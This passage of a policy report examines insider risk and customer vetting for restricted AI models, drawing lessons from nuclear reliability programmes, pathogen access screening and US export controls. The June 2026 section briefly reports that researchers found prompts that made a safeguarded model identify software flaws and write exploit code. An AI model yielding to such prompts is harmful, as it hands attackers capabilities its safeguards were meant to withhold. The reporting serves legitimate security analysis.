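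Checks may also screen for the wrong motive. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) cites an analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the sole motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 7% of those who began in 1990 or later. In the later group, 57% acted solely out of divided loyalties. That group was small (the 7% was one person), but a credit check would probably have missed most of its members.

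### How a reliability programme works

The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program begins with the security investigation that a person already needs for a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official then reviews the results along with the person's work and health records, confirms they are qualified for the job, and interviews them. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain nuclear command and control jobs may also face random polygraph tests.

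After certification, the official and others must keep the person under "frequent and consistent" observation. An official can remove someone whose reliability is in doubt, and the Department of the Navy's rules (2016) also provide for reinstatement. Reinstatement matters because people are more likely to admit a problem if doing so won't end their careers. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), a review by Pentagon advisers, found that temporary disqualification carried no stigma in the nuclear programme, although the programme was extremely intrusive.

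In one year, the nuclear programme disqualified 310 of 16,498 people, or just under 2%. Of these, 140 held "critical" jobs, which require the most thorough investigation, and 170 held other jobs. The board inferred that the disqualification rate was about the same for both groups, so the more thorough investigation might add little. But the board divided both numbers by the whole workforce. Without the size of each group, nobody can tell whether the rates were similar.

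Before a laboratory may give anyone access to dangerous pathogens, the FBI must carry out a security risk assessment of the person and the government must approve them. The assessment checks applicants against a list of disqualifying facts, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and suspected links to terrorism. By 2009, the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or 0.6%. Fifty-eight of the rejected applicants appealed and 22 won. Appeals could only correct factual errors, so at least 22 of the rejections were apparently based on mistakes.

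The low rejection rate could mean that the assessment was too lenient, or that laboratories had already turned away unsuitable people. The National Research Council pointed out that nobody could tell which without knowing how many dangerous people had applied.

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1 agents, must also assess each person's suitability themselves before granting access, and continue to assess it afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program requires these laboratories to give staff ways to report worrying behaviour, both their own and their colleagues'. A laboratory can suspend or end a person's access. The programme also encourages laboratories to let people give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, without having to report this to the government.

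The AI programmes described earlier focus on deciding whom to admit. OpenAI's biology terms come closest to continuous evaluation because they require customers to watch for insider threats.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy responded to an espionage scare by giving polygraph examinations to some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000, including ten spies, to show what such a test could achieve. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, higher than the research gave reason to expect, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

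| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to accuse few loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. Investigators would have to look into all of them, and two spies would still pass. With the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. A high overall accuracy rate is therefore almost no evidence that a check detects rare insiders.

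Real results would probably be worse, because nearly all the research concerned specific incidents, such as a mock theft, for which the question is clear and the examiner can find out the true answer. Screening questions are vaguer, and trained spies may know how to control their responses. The CIA traitor Aldrich Ames passed his polygraph tests. When an agency tests job applicants, it also has to infer future conduct from past conduct, for example by treating a lie about drug use as a sign of future spying.

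Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. No such test exists for spying, so the council advised that, if agencies used polygraphs for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to dismissal. Cumming (2007) reported in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* that the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs for general screening in October 2006.

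The council thought polygraphs could still deter some people and prompt others to confess, because people believe they work. The same belief can make managers careless about other precautions. An AI developer that describes its users as thoroughly vetted could make the same mistake by monitoring them less.

Psychological tests don't solve the problem. Integrity tests can predict ordinary workplace misconduct, such as theft, but the council's 2009 report found no research linking their results to espionage or similar crimes. Tests for mental illness are not promising either, since studies found that imprisoned terrorists were no more likely to have a mental illness than the general population.

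### Bruce Ivins and the records nobody read

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had prepared and sent the letters alone. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

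The attribution remains disputed. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at Ivins's laboratory. In the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a scientific committee agreed that the genetic similarities were consistent with that finding but said the data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

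A court-authorised panel, made up mainly of psychiatrists, reviewed how the Army had screened Ivins. It found that he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he left this history off his annual medical forms but gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. The investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read the records, even though Ivins had signed several waivers of his medical privacy. The panel said that the history would have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax.

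In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition deteriorate, and he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it either. In November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, the Army withdrew his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters. It suspended his access to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly.

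The colleagues stayed silent more than six years after the letters, so speaking up could not have stopped the attacks. The failure to read Ivins's psychiatric records is more serious, because investigators could have consulted them before he ever handled anthrax. The panel had hindsight and sealed medical records that the Justice Department obtained after his death. But its criticism of the screening would stand even if Ivins was innocent, because the people responsible for checking him had an obvious lead and did not follow it.

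A history of mental illness does not identify likely attackers. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. Barring anyone who has had treatment would exclude many harmless people and might lead others to avoid treatment or hide it.

A check for disloyalty might have failed too. Bunn and Sagan think that Ivins probably sent the letters, and that his main aim was to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, on which his career depended, rather than to kill anyone. An AI user could have a similar motive, such as causing a security scare to sell protection against it.

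### Why warnings go unreported

Bunn and Sagan found that organisations often overlook even obvious warnings. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, he had spent years openly defending suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army needed psychiatrists like him, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring Hasan's messages to a suspected terrorist.

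The pair also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which found that supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of cases. The study covered only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show how well peer reporting would distinguish saboteurs from other employees. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 includes one future saboteur, and that the saboteur and 10% of the other employees each do something that worries a colleague during the year. If colleagues report every concern, security staff will have to consider about 1,000 innocent people alongside the saboteur.

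The study also found that in 92% of cases, the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. This finding is easier to act on, because an approved firm could suspend an employee's access to a restricted model as soon as it gives them notice, without having to judge their character. It could also treat its staff better, for example by dealing with complaints and stopping managers from bullying people. Bunn and Sagan say that treating staff better costs little.

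Firms with vetted access may have a reason to keep quiet about an employee they suspect of misuse, because the whole team could lose its access if they report it. Developers could reduce this temptation by promising not to punish a firm that reports a problem promptly and cooperates.

### Security professionals who became attackers

Vetted tiers for cybersecurity rely heavily on the assumption that people who defend computers for a living are unlikely to attack them. Three Americans who worked in the industry carried out such attacks in 2023. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to extort money with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Angelo Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026.

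CyberScoop reported that Goldberg managed responses to cyberattacks at the security company Sygnia and that Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims at DigitalMint. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes how the three men obtained the ransomware from a criminal group in return for 20% of any ransom. They extorted about $1.2 million from one victim and leaked patient data from a doctor's office.

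Martino was also a negotiator. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, attackers paid him to reveal the confidential negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients so that they could demand larger ransoms. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison, and the other two to four years each.

All three could probably have shown a developer genuine evidence of defensive work. An employer's background check would have found nothing unless someone had already discovered the crimes. Martin joined Martino's firm after the conspiracy began, and the two could then have vouched for each other as colleagues.

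Three cases are too few to show how common such criminals are in a large industry, and there is no reason to think that security professionals are less honest than anyone else. But the three criminals' jobs gave them the skills to carry out attacks and, in Martino's case, access to victims' secrets. A security job, like the certificates that Anthropic accepts, is therefore better evidence of skill than of good intentions.

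### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and its restricted model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using the model since the day of the announcement, though Anthropic confirmed much less than this.

| Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|
| It was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems | The group got in partly because one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic |
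| It had no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems or affected its own core systems | The group had used the model regularly and still had access |
| It gave no account of the group's motives | The group was curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks |

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence about what else it did, since people who had attacked someone would have strong reason to deny it.

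If Bloomberg's account is right, checks on the Glasswing partners could not have prevented the breach, because the access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer is therefore also trusting its own employees and contractors, and the staff of any company that hosts or tests the model. A limit on each customer's users does not cover these people.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and he thought each addition to the group made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He also concluded that China must already have obtained access, but he offered no direct evidence.

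### The chance of at least one insider

Lindner's point about numbers follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of n people has a probability p of misusing their access during a year. The chance that a particular person does not misuse it is 1−p. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is:

1 − (1−p)^n

If 200 organisations have 75 users each, 15,000 people have access. If each person has, for illustration, a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year, the chance of at least one case that year is about 78%, and the average number of cases is 1.5. Over three years, the chance of at least one case rises to about 99%.

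| Users at each of 200 organisations | If p is 1 in 100,000 | If p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Nobody knows the real value of p for any AI programme, and the result depends heavily on it. Halving p through better screening has almost the same effect as halving n by admitting fewer people. For a programme of 15,000 people, either change would reduce the result from 78% to about 53%. A developer can easily confirm that it has halved the number of users, but it may never find out whether a new background check has halved p.

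People do not always act independently. Colleagues may conspire, or one criminal group may bribe several people. For the same average p, such coordination makes a year without misuse more likely, but each case may involve more people and do more damage. The formula also treats all misuse alike, so an employee who lets a friend try the model counts the same as one who uses it to attack a hospital.

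### Limiting what one insider can do

The table strongly supports giving fewer people access, but then fewer defenders can use the model. If five people at each organisation have access instead of 75, they may become a bottleneck, and busy colleagues may start borrowing their accounts. A seat limit works best if the firm chooses the people who need the model most and removes access from those who stop using it.

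Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before someone does something dangerous. It can stop a lone insider, but Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. If the rule stopped every lone insider among the 15,000 people but none of the conspiracies, the expected number of cases would fall from 1.5 a year to 0.15, and the chance of at least one in a year would fall from 78% to about 14%. In practice, approvers would also make mistakes, and some would approve whatever a trusted colleague asked for. Coercion can defeat the rule too. The Northern Bank's vault needed two managers to open it, so the thieves took both their families hostage.

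The Defense Science Board was sceptical about two-person rules in laboratories because the second person is expensive, can't watch continuously and may miss the theft of a tiny sample. The insider can also see when the second person looks away. Requiring a colleague's approval should work better for an AI model, because the colleague can read a written request before the model acts on it. But an AI agent may take thousands of steps a day, and nobody can review them all. A firm could instead require approval for a few decisions, such as attacking a new target or taking a finished exploit out of a test system.

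The board preferred improved video monitoring, because staff do not know when someone is watching. Most laboratories kept recordings for only 30 to 45 days, although an investigator might need them months or years later, and the people watching the screens were often not experts in laboratory work. The board recommended keeping recordings longer and having senior staff check random samples. A firm could likewise keep its logs of prompts and outputs longer and have experienced testers check a random selection. Keeping logs longer also creates a risk, since they may contain working exploits or clients' secrets that another insider could steal.

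Logs are less useful if the insider can read or change them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. Separation of duties, which divides the steps of a sensitive job among different people, makes it harder for an insider to get at the logs. In a testing firm, one person could confirm that the client has authorised an attack, another could run the model, and a third, without access to the model, could keep the logs. A firm with six testers may not have enough staff to do this, so the developer might have to keep the logs.

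These measures don't work if firms only pretend to follow them. Until 2003, the contractor that guarded the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee received top marks in security exercises and $2.2 million in bonuses. Its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. An AI developer that relies on customers to confirm their own safeguards gives them a similar incentive to look secure. The developer could ask an independent tester to request improper access, unannounced, through a cooperating employee and see whether anyone at the firm refuses or reports it.

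Strict controls can also drive away the people a programme most needs. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity warned in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that an overly burdensome reliability programme could deter responsible scientists from working with dangerous pathogens. Security researchers can leave more easily, because they can often use a less restricted model from another developer. The strictest measures therefore make most sense for the few tasks where one insider could do exceptional harm, with lighter rules for everyday defensive work.

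## How export control checks the end user and the end use

A machine tool that shapes turbine blades for airliners can also shape parts for missiles, and its manufacturer can't control what the buyer makes with it. Governments therefore check who will use such goods and for what purpose. The United States has the most developed system of this kind, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Administration Regulations.

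### One sale, from classification to inspection

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell one of these tools to a Malaysian maker of aircraft parts. The manufacturer first classifies the tool by comparing its features with a government list of controlled goods. The classification and the destination usually determine whether the sale needs a licence. An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS, which processed 3,700 such requests in 2023, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

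The manufacturer then screens the buyer, the shipping agent and the final recipient against government lists of restricted parties. It also looks for red flags, which are signs that the buyer or the stated purpose may be false. Looking for them is the first step in the Bureau of Industry and Security's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. Typical red flags are a customer who won't discuss the end use, an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, and a refusal of routine installation or training. The manufacturer should clear up any red flag before it goes ahead.

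For many controlled sales, the buyer signs a statement naming the end user and the intended use. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement, but inspectors can later check its specific claims.

If the sale needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each makes its own recommendation, and a formal process settles disagreements. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A licence can carry conditions, such as limits on sending certain technology to China.

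The reviewers don't always see everything the government knows about a buyer. BIS keeps its reports on foreign companies in a separate classified system that few people in the other departments can open. GAO found that officials sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute process, in which BIS would share more information. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale.

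After delivery, BIS may carry out a post-shipment verification. A specialist in the United States chooses the shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer then visits to check whether the tool is there and whether the company is using it as promised. BIS rates the result "favourable", "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company. It should put companies with an unfavourable or unverified result on an internal watch list and investigate those with an unfavourable one.

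### Rules that depend on the buyer

Part 744 of the regulations contains controls on particular end users and end uses. They can apply even to goods that normally need no licence. An exporter needs a licence to sell an ordinary pump, for example, if it knows that the pump is for a chemical weapons plant.

The law firm Davis Polk, discussing BIS's advice to banks, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, conscious disregard of facts and wilful blindness. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions.

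The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that the government reasonably believes are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to sell them goods covered by their listing. How much this restricts a listed company depends on how readily BIS grants licences. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly China's SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

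A listed company may get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary whose name is not on the list. BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Listed parties' shares are added together, so the rule would cover a company in which one listed firm owns 30% and another 25% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). An exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't determine its share would need a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

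The rule applied for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on 10 November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so in December 2026 a listed company's subsidiary is still not automatically restricted. Even if the rule returns, a listed company could avoid it by holding only 49% of an affiliate, provided that no other listed party owns a share.

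Validated End-User status, by contrast, makes sales to trusted buyers easier. BIS examines a foreign company once, and exporters can then send approved goods to its approved sites without a licence for each shipment. An AI developer does something similar when it approves an organisation and lets it add its own staff as users. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China used to receive American equipment without individual licences, which BIS called a loophole. In September 2025, BIS published a rule revoking Validated End-User authorisations in China, and exporters now need licences to supply those factories.

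### How often inspectors visit, and what they find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. That is about six checks for every 100 licence applications. The comparison is rough because BIS also checks shipments that needed no licence.

Coverage looks far thinner when measured against all trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, or about one in 14,600. In reply to a similar comparison in an audit on Russia, BIS reasonably objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk. The share of sensitive shipments that receive a visit would be a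 better measure, but the audits don't report it.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives results for 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Nearly 20% of BIS's checks did not have a favourable result, which BIS cited as evidence that the checks work. The checks did find problems, but BIS tries to choose suspicious shipments, so the figure doesn't show how common diversion is among the shipments it doesn't check. The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports. More than a third of the cases it closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The share fell below a third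 in 2025. The two programmes cover different goods and select cases differently, so their figures don't show which is stricter.

It is also doubtful that BIS chose the most suspicious shipments. Its specialists searched millions of records largely by hand. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's own targeting guide.

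BIS did not always act on what it found. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. BIS never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on its watch list, and added one of the others nearly two years late. In the China audit, 23 of the 642 verifications had never taken place, and managers learned this only from the auditors.

The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would encourage officers to rush. AI developers face the same risk if they judge reviewers by how many applications each one processes. But without an estimate of the coverage it needs, an agency can't tell whether it has enough inspectors.

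During the period of the Russia audit, BIS had only 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported that a single officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and its head asked Congress for 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The licensing side had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the number of applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023.

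### How AI chips reached China through false end users

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, where demand for them is high, so preventing their diversion is a hard test of end-user checks. In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company, to China. BIS values the servers at $2.5 billion. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker.

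The Justice Department alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order the servers as if they were for that company. According to the indictment, which CFO Dive quotes, a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company that placed the orders existed, so checking its registration would not have revealed the fraud.

Inspections did not reveal it either. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say inspectors saw non-working dummies, because the real machines were already gone. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that in December a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an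 assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They described a senior manager at Nvidia as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The table compares this case with three American prosecutions described by EconoTimes. All the details are allegations. The last column lists a check that might have exposed each scheme.

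| Case | How the sale looked legitimate | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | The buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company with no completed deals | Asking why a property company needed AI chips |
| Los Angeles | Valid-looking paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, which needed no licence then | A visit to the destination after delivery |
| Houston | A warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN | Opening the boxes before they left the country |
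| Taiwan | A manager at the chipmaker was involved; 74 of the 130 servers reached China | Review by someone outside the sales team |

Janford fits a standard red flag, and a clerk might have noticed it with an online search. An insider at the manufacturer is harder to catch because the seller's staff supply much of the information the government relies on.

Some chips are sold within the United States before they are exported, and such a sale normally needs no export licence. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that CBS News found Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some of these firms had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

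The prosecutions don't show how many chips reach China in total, because they cover only schemes that investigators discovered and their figures measure different things. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case covers the whole alleged conspiracy, while the indictment says that some of the equipment went on to China. In Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, the $300 million is the value of the servers that a company owner allegedly helped to smuggle. Large cases show that false end users could get past the checks repeatedly, but not what share of attempts succeeded.

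In November 2026 BIS responded by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason. BIS can now question a buyer in those countries before the chips leave, but it still needs people who can tell a real data centre from a staged one. The rule also covers remote use of chips, which the next section discusses.

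### What an AI provider can see that an exporter cannot

An exporter may never see a machine again after delivering it, and the buyer can show an inspector a room of dummy servers. Using a hosted AI model, however, requires sending requests that the provider may be able to examine. The provider loses much of this advantage over the exporter if it agrees to zero data retention or if a cloud platform keeps the records.

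The provider can also close an account, whereas a smuggled server may keep working in China for years after the smuggler goes to prison.

Neither an exporter nor a provider can take back what a customer has already made. BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design tools to listed parties in China, but those parties could keep any designs they had produced with the tools.

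### Red flags, stated uses and later checks for AI customers

Reviewing customers as thoroughly as export licence applicants would be practical for vetted tiers of AI access but not for ordinary accounts. BIS has 218 licensing positions for 30,500 applications a year, or about 140 applications per position. At that rate, a provider with ten million users would need more than 70,000 reviewers, while one that vets 5,000 organisations would need about 36. The real numbers could be higher, because other departments help review export licences, or lower, because BIS's licensing staff also have other duties.

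Red flags are easier to use on a large scale because software can look for some of them. A provider could flag a six-person testing firm whose account is busy day and night from three countries, or a property company that suddenly asks about virus genetics. Most flagged customers may have an innocent explanation, so the provider should ask for one, as exporters do, rather than ban them immediately. Publishing the full list of red flags would help honest customers avoid suspicion, but it would also help dishonest ones prepare their answers.

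A stated end use is less informative for a general-purpose model than for a machine tool. If a customer writes "security research", almost any request about hacking will fit. The statement becomes useful when it is specific enough for the provider to identify requests that fall outside it. For example, a security testing firm could list the networks its clients have authorised it to attack, and the provider could question any request that names a different one.

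An export licence covers particular goods and lasts for a limited time, so the exporter eventually has to apply again. An AI provider could likewise renew vetted access every year, after confirming that the firm still does the same work and that the approved people still work there. Renewal takes little effort if nothing has changed, and it would remove forgotten accounts that a thief might otherwise use.

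Later inspections would help too, if the customer can't stage them. BIS generally gives notice of its visits, partly because it needs foreign governments to cooperate, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used the time to prepare. An AI provider can first check its own logs without warning anyone. It could then call an approved tester through the employer's main switchboard and ask about last week's work. The failures at BIS suggest that the provider should also record how many planned checks took place and how quickly staff acted on bad results.

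In its export control guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises banks to check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. An AI provider could likewise ask a business that redeploys its model to screen its largest clients, though asking for the same check on a million users of a free chatbot would hardly be practical.

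The legal pressure on exporters is harder for an AI developer to copy. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, and an exporter that ignores a red flag risks a penalty. Every American exporter also has to follow the Entity List, so a listed company can't simply try another American supplier. A developer's own vetting rules bind only that developer, and a customer it refuses may be able to buy a similar model elsewhere.

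Providers of permissive cybersecurity models should probably also do most of their checks before giving a customer access. In 2025, BIS did the opposite, making 33 times as many checks after shipment as before licensing. That is reasonable for a machine that takes months to install and stays useful for years, since a late discovery can still prevent much of the misuse. But a customer with a permissive cybersecurity model could do serious harm within hours of getting access.

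## Restricting AI models by nationality, location and ownership

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave a country. In June 2026 the US government used them to decide who could send requests to two AI models, even though the models stayed on their servers.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found that certain prompts got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

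At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department that took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American citizens.

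Anthropic could not have complied with the order by checking users' locations. More than 20 million people who live in the United States are not citizens, so admitting everyone with an American network address would have broken the order. Many requests also arrive without anyone logging in, because customers build models into internal tools and agents that send requests automatically (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If a company in Chicago runs a coding tool that uses one API key for all its programmers, Anthropic can't distinguish a Canadian programmer's requests from an American's. Only the company could do that, and only if its tool recorded who made each request.

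Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners included over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

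| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with more partners under discussion |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes more sense if it depended on what Anthropic could check than if it reflected the government's judgement of the models. Anthropic could check whether an organisation was on a list of about 100, and it no longer had to sort those organisations' staff by nationality.

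The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Neither change concerned nationality. The government had restricted who could use the model because a limit on what it could be used for had failed, and it lifted the restriction after Anthropic fixed that limit.

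### Why using a model counted as an export

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a visiting French colleague is treated as exporting it to France, because the colleague can take the knowledge home. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which explicitly lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports too.

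The export regulations do not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, even though they hold foreign passports. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which, taken literally, would include permanent residents. Under the usual legal definition, even a perfect passport check would not have been enough to decide whom to admit.

Applying this idea to a hosted model extended it, because the French colleague sees the chip design itself, while someone who uses Claude sees only its answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

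The Commerce Department cited two powers in its letter. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for using the second power, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. One Anthropic customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

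### The case for the order and the case against it

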